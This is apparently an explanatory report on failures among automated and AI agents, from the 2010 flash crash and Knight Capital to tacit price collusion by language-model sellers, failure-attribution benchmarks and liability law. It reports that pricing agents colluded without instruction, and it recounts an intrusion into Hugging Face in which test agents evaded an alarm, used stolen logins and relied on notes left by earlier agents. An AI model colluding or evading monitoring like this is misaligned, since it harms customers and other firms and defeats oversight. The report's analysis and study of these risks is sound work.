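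Two well-documented accidents from before language models involved trading programs that followed fixed rules. The flash crash of 2010 arose from the interaction of many firms' programs, while Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came mainly from its own mistake.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had dropped 55% since early morning.

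At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

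High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so at 2:41 they started selling. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. But much of this volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price fell by 1.7%.

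A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can accelerate. Suppose traders resell each contract the fund sells k times within a minute, so each sale adds 1 + k to the volume. The fund's program then sells another 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, each contract sold leads to 0.54 more, and the effect fades. If k is 15, it leads to 1.44 more, and sales keep growing until something else stops them. The threshold is about ten resales, where each contract sold leads to one more. The spread of errors among agents has a similar threshold.

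Other traders carried the fall into the share market by buying cheap E-Mini contracts and selling shares. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares all day had programs that paused when prices moved sharply, so staff could check for bad data or unexpected risks. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. A few sellers' orders were matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms never expected anyone to accept, and shares sold for a penny.

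At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The E-Mini began to recover soon afterwards, and most shares were back to normal prices by about 3:00. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. More than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel them.

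### Was any program faulty?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, compared E-Mini trading on 6 May with the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders and found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

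This makes the crash an emergent failure. The high-frequency programs behaved as usual, so a test of any one of them would probably have found nothing wrong. The fund's program also worked as instructed. Telling it to ignore the price was a poor choice for such a large sale on a volatile day, but it was dangerous mainly because of how other programs reacted.

Researchers still disagree about how much the sale contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data firm Nanex thought the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately, while a later study found that half of its orders were of that kind. Another study found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

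### Knight Capital's forgotten server

Knight Capital was a large broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician forgot to update this software on one of its eight servers in July 2012. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that the code used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the code since.

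The update reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually review such messages.

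This was mainly a deployment failure, because a second technician could have found the missing update by checking the server, without knowing anything about other firms' programs. Poor communication within Knight's system also contributed, because one component recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the component that was sending them. The mistake also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

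The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards. The case was the agency's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### Many agents making the same trade

One fear about AI agents is that many will sell at once. This can happen because they copy one another, which is called herding, or because they run on the same model and draw the same conclusion from the same news.

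Suppose 100 trading agents each sell on 10% of days, and prices collapse if 30 or more sell on the same day. If the agents decide independently, prices collapse less than once in ten million days. If 30% of each agent's sales come from a cause that makes all the agents sell on the same day, prices collapse on 3% of days, or about once a month. If the agents always decide alike, prices collapse on 10% of days. Each agent sells equally often in all three cases, so a firm that looked only at its own agent couldn't tell which case it was in.

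A similar pattern may explain why automated trading can look safe for long periods. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse.

Some evidence suggests that language-model agents would act alike under pressure. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This is consistent with the similar choices Anthropic's agents made outside markets. Anthropic warns that a system is more likely to collapse suddenly if its agents all make the same bet.

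The game is only a rough guide to trading, because real firms' agents would have different instructions, holdings and data. Agents that reason alike could even steady a market. If a share's price falls well below its underlying value and every agent detects this, they will all have reason to buy.

The danger is greatest when agents can't tell why a price is falling. In 2010, several firms told investigators they had withdrawn from the market partly because so many prices were falling at once that they feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about. Each firm's fear was reasonable, but their withdrawal pushed prices down further and made a disaster look more likely to everyone else. Agents that treat falling prices as evidence of bad news could repeat this much faster.

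### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Pricing agents could harm customers in a calmer way, by keeping prices high without anyone telling them to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this with two sellers of similar products that cost each seller 1 per unit. In a version of their market, a seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

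100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units in each period. The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. The table shows the profits that follow from this formula.

| Prices | Price-cutter's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive price) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 (monopoly price) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.93 | 41.1 | 20.1 |

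At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price gives them the highest combined profit, but each can gain in the short term by undercutting the other. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 gains 7.4 in that period. If its rival then drops to 1.47 and stays there, the seller earns 11.4 less in every later period than if prices had stayed high. The expectation of a price war can therefore keep both prices at 1.93 even if the sellers never communicate.

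Earlier studies found that simpler programs can learn to behave this way. Fish and colleagues describe experiments with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. In a 2020 study by Calvano and others, Q-learning programs kept prices above the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed in 2024 that such programs could also help speculators in financial markets sustain profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, cited their work as a reason to worry that trading programs might cooperate at other investors' expense.

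Those results left some doubt about whether the problem would arise in practice, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no such training for each new market.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents each set one seller's prices for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for itself. The agents couldn't message each other and weren't told that the other seller was a program.

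The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and another added that a lower price usually brings more sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices were generally above the competitive level. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Some prices exceeded the monopoly level, which reduces both sellers' profits, so the agents weren't simply calculating the most profitable cartel prices.

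The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose substantially, which is much stronger evidence than the notes alone that concern about price wars affected pricing.

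The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats the experiment with another model and lists the original results for comparison. With the profitability prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the agent's total reduction would approach 2 cents.

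In the example above, that response would be too small to deter a price cut. A seller that cut its price to 1.66 would still earn about 39 per period, up from 33.7. The high prices may therefore depend more on the agents expecting a price war than on how they actually respond to price cuts, although an average can hide a few severe reactions.

The original experiments used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, but Fish and colleagues have since found the same pattern with GPT-5.2. Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market instead of matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to supply did this, much as two shops might if one sold mostly kettles and the other mostly toasters.

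### More sellers and a public price list

Having more sellers should make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share of the profit and has more to gain by undercutting the rest. Suppose n sellers of identical products share a monopoly profit equally. One of them can take the whole profit for a single period by charging slightly less, but a price war then leaves it with nothing. If profit in the next period is worth δ times as much as profit now, keeping the price high is at least as good when

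1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875. Sellers that set prices once a year might not meet the higher threshold. Agents that change prices every few minutes have a δ very close to 1, so even eight of them could keep prices high if they notice price cuts quickly.

Anthropic tested three to eight agents in a game of this kind. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

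When Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove that customers paid too much, because competing sellers of identical goods could also end up with the same price, just above their costs. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, so the agents' explicit agreement on minimum prices is clearer evidence of harm.

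Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found firms' markups grew faster after the firms adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better information about what customers will pay. Several companies, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

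A regulator can't prevent this problem just by banning instructions to collude, because none of the sellers in these experiments received any. Garra tested three other remedies on agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. These agents raised prices less than GPT-4 had, but the prompt about profitability still produced higher prices than the prompt about sales.

One remedy tested was a warning in the agents' prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another was a simulated regulator that deducted penalties based on the size and duration of any overcharging. The agents saw only that their profits were lower, and there was no clear sign in their notes that they knew why. A third remedy was to add a seller that chose random prices close to the old competitive level.

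The table shows the results for the profitability prompt. The third column shows how far prices had risen from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

| Remedy | Average price | Position between competitive and monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Penalties | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
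| New seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The new seller had the largest effect, but extra competition lowers prices anyway. Garra allowed for this by using a lower competitive price of 1.38 in that test, and the agents still priced below it. A regulator would find it hard to add a seller to a real market, so penalties look more practical. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test used only one model and seven runs for each remedy.

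Prosecutors are also putting pressure on companies. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He warned that a company can't claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

### What a trading halt can do

The exchange's five-second halt in 2010 stopped buying and selling together, whereas the pauses that individual firms had built into their programs each removed a possible buyer while others kept selling. During the halt, traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. This loosened the coupling between the programs and gave buyers time to return. Prices recovered even though the fund's program went on selling for about five more minutes.

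The market-wide safeguards of the time never triggered, although some individual shares lost almost all their value. The SEC therefore approved five-minute halts for any major share whose price changed by 10% within five minutes. Another safeguard, limit up-limit down, blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2020), lists bands of 5%, 10% and 20%, with wider ones for some shares. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38.

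These rules target sudden moves, so a steady fall may not trigger them. A share that loses 1% every minute loses about 45% of its value in an hour, but its price stays only about 2.5% below its recent average and never leaves a 5% band.

A halt also can't make anyone want to buy. On 24 August 2015, the E-Mini fell by its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and the exchange halted trading in it for five minutes. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC note, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund still opened 5.2% below its previous close. Prices might have fallen further without the halt, but it didn't reverse the fall as the 2010 halt had. For agents that reason alike, a halt would help most if people had time to step in or new information arrived. Otherwise, the agents might reach the same conclusion again and resume selling.

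### What a position limit can do

A position limit caps how much a trader or firm can hold. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it didn't automatically stop new orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost roughly 7% of that amount. At the same rate, Knight would have lost about $140,000 on a $2 million position.

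An automatic limit could therefore have turned a ruinous mistake into a small one. Such a limit works well for this kind of failure because one firm caused the problem and could see all its own orders, but it can't control what many firms do together. If a hundred agents each sell $2 million of shares, they can all stay within their own limits and still sell $200 million in total, much as the shop's service agents together exceeded the cap on goodwill credit.

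Tight limits on holdings can make a crash worse. The high-frequency traders in 2010 protected themselves by keeping their holdings small, so they soon had to sell what they had just bought. With larger holdings, they could have absorbed more of the fund's sale, but they would have risked heavier losses if prices didn't recover.

Neither tool would catch pricing agents that quietly overcharge, because their prices don't jump and they don't build up large positions. A regulator would have to compare their prices with the prices competition would produce. Garra could calculate that benchmark exactly because the simulation's costs and demand were known, but in a real market the regulator would have to estimate both.

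## Who caused a failure, and who answers for it?

When a shop's agents pay the wrong refund, the shop needs to know what to repair, and someone has to cover any loss. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for finding which agent, at which step, caused a failure. Accountability is separate, because a firm may owe a customer money even if nobody finds the faulty step.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may not find a cause. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but the step that mattered may be hard to recognise. The harm may also have come from many actions that were each reasonable, rather than from any single step.

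### Would correcting the error have changed the outcome?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the test that many later studies use. An error is *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the refund for the broken kettle, the reader guessed which of two orders the customer meant. If it had asked, the shop would have paid £40 instead of £65, so the guess was a decisive error. The payer made no error, since it sent the sum the checker had approved. The final check was weak, but it ran after the payment, so a better one would have revealed the overpayment without preventing it.

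The checker is harder to judge, because it could have prevented the failure by asking how the reader chose the order. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the reader, whose error came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. The shop's checker only had to apply the refund rules, so the reader is at fault under their rule too. If the shop had also told the checker to confirm the order, the same run would count as the checker's failure.

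The test also depends on what the agents do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do everything else correctly. Suppose the reader had earlier misspelled the customer's name in a note that nobody used. Correcting the spelling and doing all the later work perfectly would produce the right refund, so the misspelling would count as the cause. If the agents carried on as they normally would, the refund would still be wrong. The experts who labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for the most serious mistakes.

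### How often can AI find the cause?

Those three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. Zhang and colleagues published the labelled failures as a benchmark called Who&When, and tested whether GPT-4o could find the same causes. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading it one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy, compared with 11.6% for random guessing.

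Newer methods first trace which earlier steps each step took information from. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the final answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA links the three steps, compares the table with how the second agent used it, and identifies step 16 as the cause.

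In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent draws a map of this kind and another checks it against the log. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt that isn't working. The table shows results on Who&When, a benchmark with two groups, teams generated by a program and one system designed by hand. For these two methods, the table combines the separate results for each group.

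| Study | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each task | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 69% | 45% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 69% | 47% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The 2025 figures give the two groups equal weight. Weighting every failure equally, as the other rows do, would raise 14.2% to about 16%.

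Much of the progress comes from better models. When Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole log, it identified the right step in 46.4% of the generated teams' failures, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o. Their map raised Opus 5's accuracy to 55.2%. Failures in the hand-designed system, whose logs run to as many as 130 steps, are still much harder to trace, and Liao and colleagues identified the right step in only 32.8% of them.

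Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, an easier test. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, so they knew the cause. On 300 of these runs, DeFA named the right step 80.3% of the time. But the same model scored 69.7% by simply reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original Who&When. Most of the increase therefore comes from the benchmark, probably because one planted error in an otherwise good run is easier to spot than the first important mistake among several natural ones.

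These methods are more useful for deciding what to repair than for assigning blame. Across all the failures of the hand-designed system, even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified the agent that caused the most. A shop can use such a count to decide which agent to improve. But a customer or a court wants to know which agent was at fault for one refund, and the best method in the table still identifies the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time.

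### Missing records

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in it can't be reliably explained from such logs. In the shop, such a log would contain the reader's message, "Broken kettle, £65, refund requested", but not the search result listing both orders, so an investigator would have no reason to think the reader had guessed.

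Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with fuller records, including each agent's instructions and what it read. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, an AI investigator identified the agent that caused the failure 66% of the time and the step where it happened 30% of the time. Without the extra records, its accuracy was 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the job raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

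Reid and colleagues treat missing records and unrecognised steps as problems that better record-keeping can solve. These results suggest that it solves them only partly, since the investigator still missed about two-thirds of the steps.

### Complete records and different answers

People who read the same complete record can also disagree about the cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts separately label 289 logs. The experts disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas about how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect agents to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to solve the problem by writing code.

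In and colleagues conclude that there can be several valid answers to which step caused a failure, and they rank steps by how many experts blame them. They argue that AI models scored badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accept only one answer. This probably explains part of the low scores, but DeFA also missed about a fifth of the planted errors, whose cause was known.

An expert who reads a log can only judge what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators should find out by rerunning the system from the moment in question with only the suspected cause changed.

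The restored system has to match the original closely, which is harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. After the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases.

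Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the shop reruns the kettle refund 20 times without changes and pays the wrong sum 14 times. It then reruns the refund 20 times with the reader told to ask the customer instead of guessing, and pays the wrong sum once. The reader's guess was then very likely an important cause, even though the refund sometimes comes out right without the correction. The shop would have to run these tests with simulated payments and a simulated customer.

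### Harm without a decisive step

Correcting one action at a time works badly when harm builds up from several actions. In the earlier goodwill credit example, three agents each gave the same customer £15 and together exceeded the £40 limit. Removing any one payment would have brought the total down to £30, so all three pass the test and the earliest counts as the cause, although the first agent had no reason to refuse.

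With four payments, the total is £60, and removing any one still leaves £45. No payment now passes the test, even though the customer has received more. Reid and colleagues say that such harm can only be attributed to all the agents together. For the shop, it's more useful to blame the missing running total, a design flaw that doesn't appear as a step in any log.

An agent can also fail by doing too little. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs of single agents handling airline and retail customers. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained an action that they could identify as making success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the job.

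When an agent gives up, researchers often label that point as the decisive step, which makes some benchmarks misleadingly easy. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a confirmed decisive action, it did about as well as chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much better a method does than the best rule of this kind. Several published methods still clearly outperform such rules on other benchmarks.

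### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Confirming the decisive step doesn't settle who should answer for the failure, because an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. The shop's refund also involved many people. Someone trained the model, someone wrote the reader's instructions, someone designed a handoff with no place for a second order, and a manager allowed payments without approval.

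The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her examples include the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She also warned that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that companies claim ownership of software but refuse liability for it.

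Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes cases where nobody has done anything wrong, unlike the problem of many hands, where several people may each have done so. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can understand and control. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, and it then seems unfair to blame either of them for what it does.

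The argument is strongest for blame over a single action. The shop couldn't have predicted that the reader would choose the £65 kettle, but it could predict that some refunds would go wrong. If its agents fail on 3% of requests and it handles 10,000 a year, it should expect about 300 failures. It also controlled whether to use the agents and whether to let them pay without approval.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

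Firms may try to close the gap by requiring a person to approve what agents do. Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can leave a person with little control taking the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident, where operators took much of the blame even though the plant gave them misleading readings.

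A clerk at the shop could end up in the same position. If the clerk has to approve 960 refunds in an eight-hour day, each one gets 30 seconds. If the screen shows only "Broken kettle, £65, refund approved", the clerk can't know there was a second kettle. The clerk's name would appear in the log beside the decision, but the clerk couldn't reasonably have caught the mistake.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and giving reviewers the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions. They also suggest inserting known mistakes to measure what share of them reviewers catch. If experienced clerks miss most of them, the shop should change the review process before it disciplines anyone.

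### Responsible without finding the faulty agent

Many legal systems already make employers pay for harm that employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Nissenbaum favoured *strict liability* for software, under which producers pay for harm from defects without anyone having to prove carelessness. A firm that deploys agents could answer for them in the same way. If the shop had refunded only £40 for the broken £65 kettle, it would owe the customer another £25, whichever agent made the mistake.

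Reid and colleagues recommend deciding who answers for a failure before anything goes wrong. An organisation can make particular people accountable for each system, approval and safeguard, instead of searching for one culprit afterwards. Whoever owned the cap on goodwill credit would then have to explain why three agents could exceed it together.

I think this is the best answer to the responsibility gap when one firm runs every agent. The customer doesn't have to investigate software they can't see, and the firm has a reason to keep good records and limit what its agents can do. Failure attribution is still useful because the firm has to find the fault to repair it.

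Making the firm that uses an agent pay for its failures is less satisfactory when several firms are involved. A small shop may have no way to inspect or change the model it uses, so if it always pays, it could end up paying for the model maker's mistakes. To share the cost fairly, the firms need to know whose agent failed. If their method identifies the wrong agent, they may also blame the wrong firm.

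### The law in December 2026

Suppose the shop rents its policy checker from a software company, the checker runs on another company's model, and the customer's own agent files the request. Between them, the agents refund £40 when the customer should have received £65. No court has set a single rule for cases involving several firms' agents, and the main laws and rulings would treat this one differently from one another.

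The closest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

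The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it involved only one firm's chatbot. Its reasoning would still help the customer against the shop, which couldn't avoid liability by blaming a checker it had rented. It would help much less if the customer's own agent had misread the shop's correct refund rules.

California bars a similar argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to every firm in the example. But each firm can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that another firm was partly at fault. The customer must also prove the rest of the case, so failure attribution remains important.

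The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

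These rules would help people harmed by AI agents from several firms. If the maker of a product and the maker of a defective part are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Courts must also consider how a product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it, which could cover some emergent failures. A claim would be harder to bring if independent agents interacted online and none was defective, because no firm would have made the combination.

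The directive wouldn't help with the refund, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It could apply if agents controlling a heating system started a fire in someone's home. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault.

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties meant to prevent harm. Makers of high-risk systems must build in logging and human oversight, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August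 2028.

Ordinary refund agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For agents that do, the Act divides duties between the firms that make a system and the firms that use it, and requires component suppliers to share information with the maker. But each firm could keep proper logs of its own agents and still be unable to match them with another firm's logs.

Firms that regularly deal with one another can fill some of these gaps by contract. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared agreements set out in advance who is liable and how to settle disputes. They leave open what the law should do when many reasonable actions together cause harm and none was decisive, or when an agent keeps running after losing contact with its owner.

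### Who answers for the Hugging Face intrusion?

The attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 shows that responsibility can be clearer than the cause. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, calls it a human failure to control the agents. Its account mentions several errors that might meet the test for a decisive error. Someone forgot to supply a file that an early task required, the agents found a way to communicate without setting off an alarm, and OpenAI restarted the tests without noticing the notes earlier agents had left.

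OpenAI should answer for the attack, whichever of these errors is blamed for it. The company developed the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, so the many people who made those decisions all belonged to one organisation. Hugging Face had no part in them.

The legal consequences are less clear. WeLiveSecurity describes cancelled login details and repaired software, but no lawsuit, fine or insurance payment. The main US law against hacking generally requires intentional access, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or company intended the access. A civil claim for negligence would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. If California law applied, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

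The other rules don't fit the intrusion well. *Moffatt* concerned what a company told its own customer. The new EU liability rules hadn't taken effect yet, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### Agents with a named owner

Establishing whose agents had attacked also took several days. According to WeLiveSecurity, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI discovered its agents' actions on 19 July, and the two companies' response teams connected the events on 20 July. Giving each agent a reliable identity could shorten such a search.

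Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own lasting identity and linking it to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Two copies of the same agent need different identities, or the log can't show which one acted. Agents shouldn't use an employee's login. If the shop's three service agents all use one manager's account and one of them gives £45 in credit, the records will show that the manager gave it.

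When an agent works for several people, the log must record both the agent's identity and whose request it was carrying out each time. Existing technology can do this within one organisation. Reid and colleagues regard a failure to identify the responsible person in that setting as a gap in the organisation's controls.

When a failure involves several firms, they have to recognise one another's identities and be able to join their records. Each firm can cryptographically sign its part of a shared log so that others can detect later changes. A signature shows that the firm stood by the record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

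In open environments, no authority can issue identities to every agent. Companies can identify the agents on their own platforms, but people who run agents on their own machines may have no one to issue identities for them and no obligation to find an issuer. An agent without an issued identity can cheat a shop and come back under a new name.

One owner can also control many agents that appear independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. A shop that trusts an agent because a hundred others recommend it may be relying on recommendations from a single owner. Linking each agent to a verified person or company would expose shared ownership, but only where people agree to use the system.

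When an agent uses stolen login details, its actions appear in the log under the victim's name. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen login details, so a record of which account acted wouldn't have shown who controlled those agents.

Even a genuine identity doesn't show which step went wrong or whether the named owner could have prevented it. A shop could make a junior employee the owner of 50 agents without giving that person the time to monitor them or the authority to switch them off. Every action would then be traceable to the employee, who would be another person in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

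## Why do people lose trust after seeing an AI make a mistake?

Staff may not want to use AI agents again after a mistake, even if their firm has fixed the faulty step and compensated the customer. Their reluctance is sensible if the agents do the job worse than people would. But people also avoid software that makes fewer mistakes than they do, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Much of the evidence comes from studies of statistical models and simple decision aids, which are more limited than AI agents. Researchers disagree about how common algorithm aversion is and what causes it.

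### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

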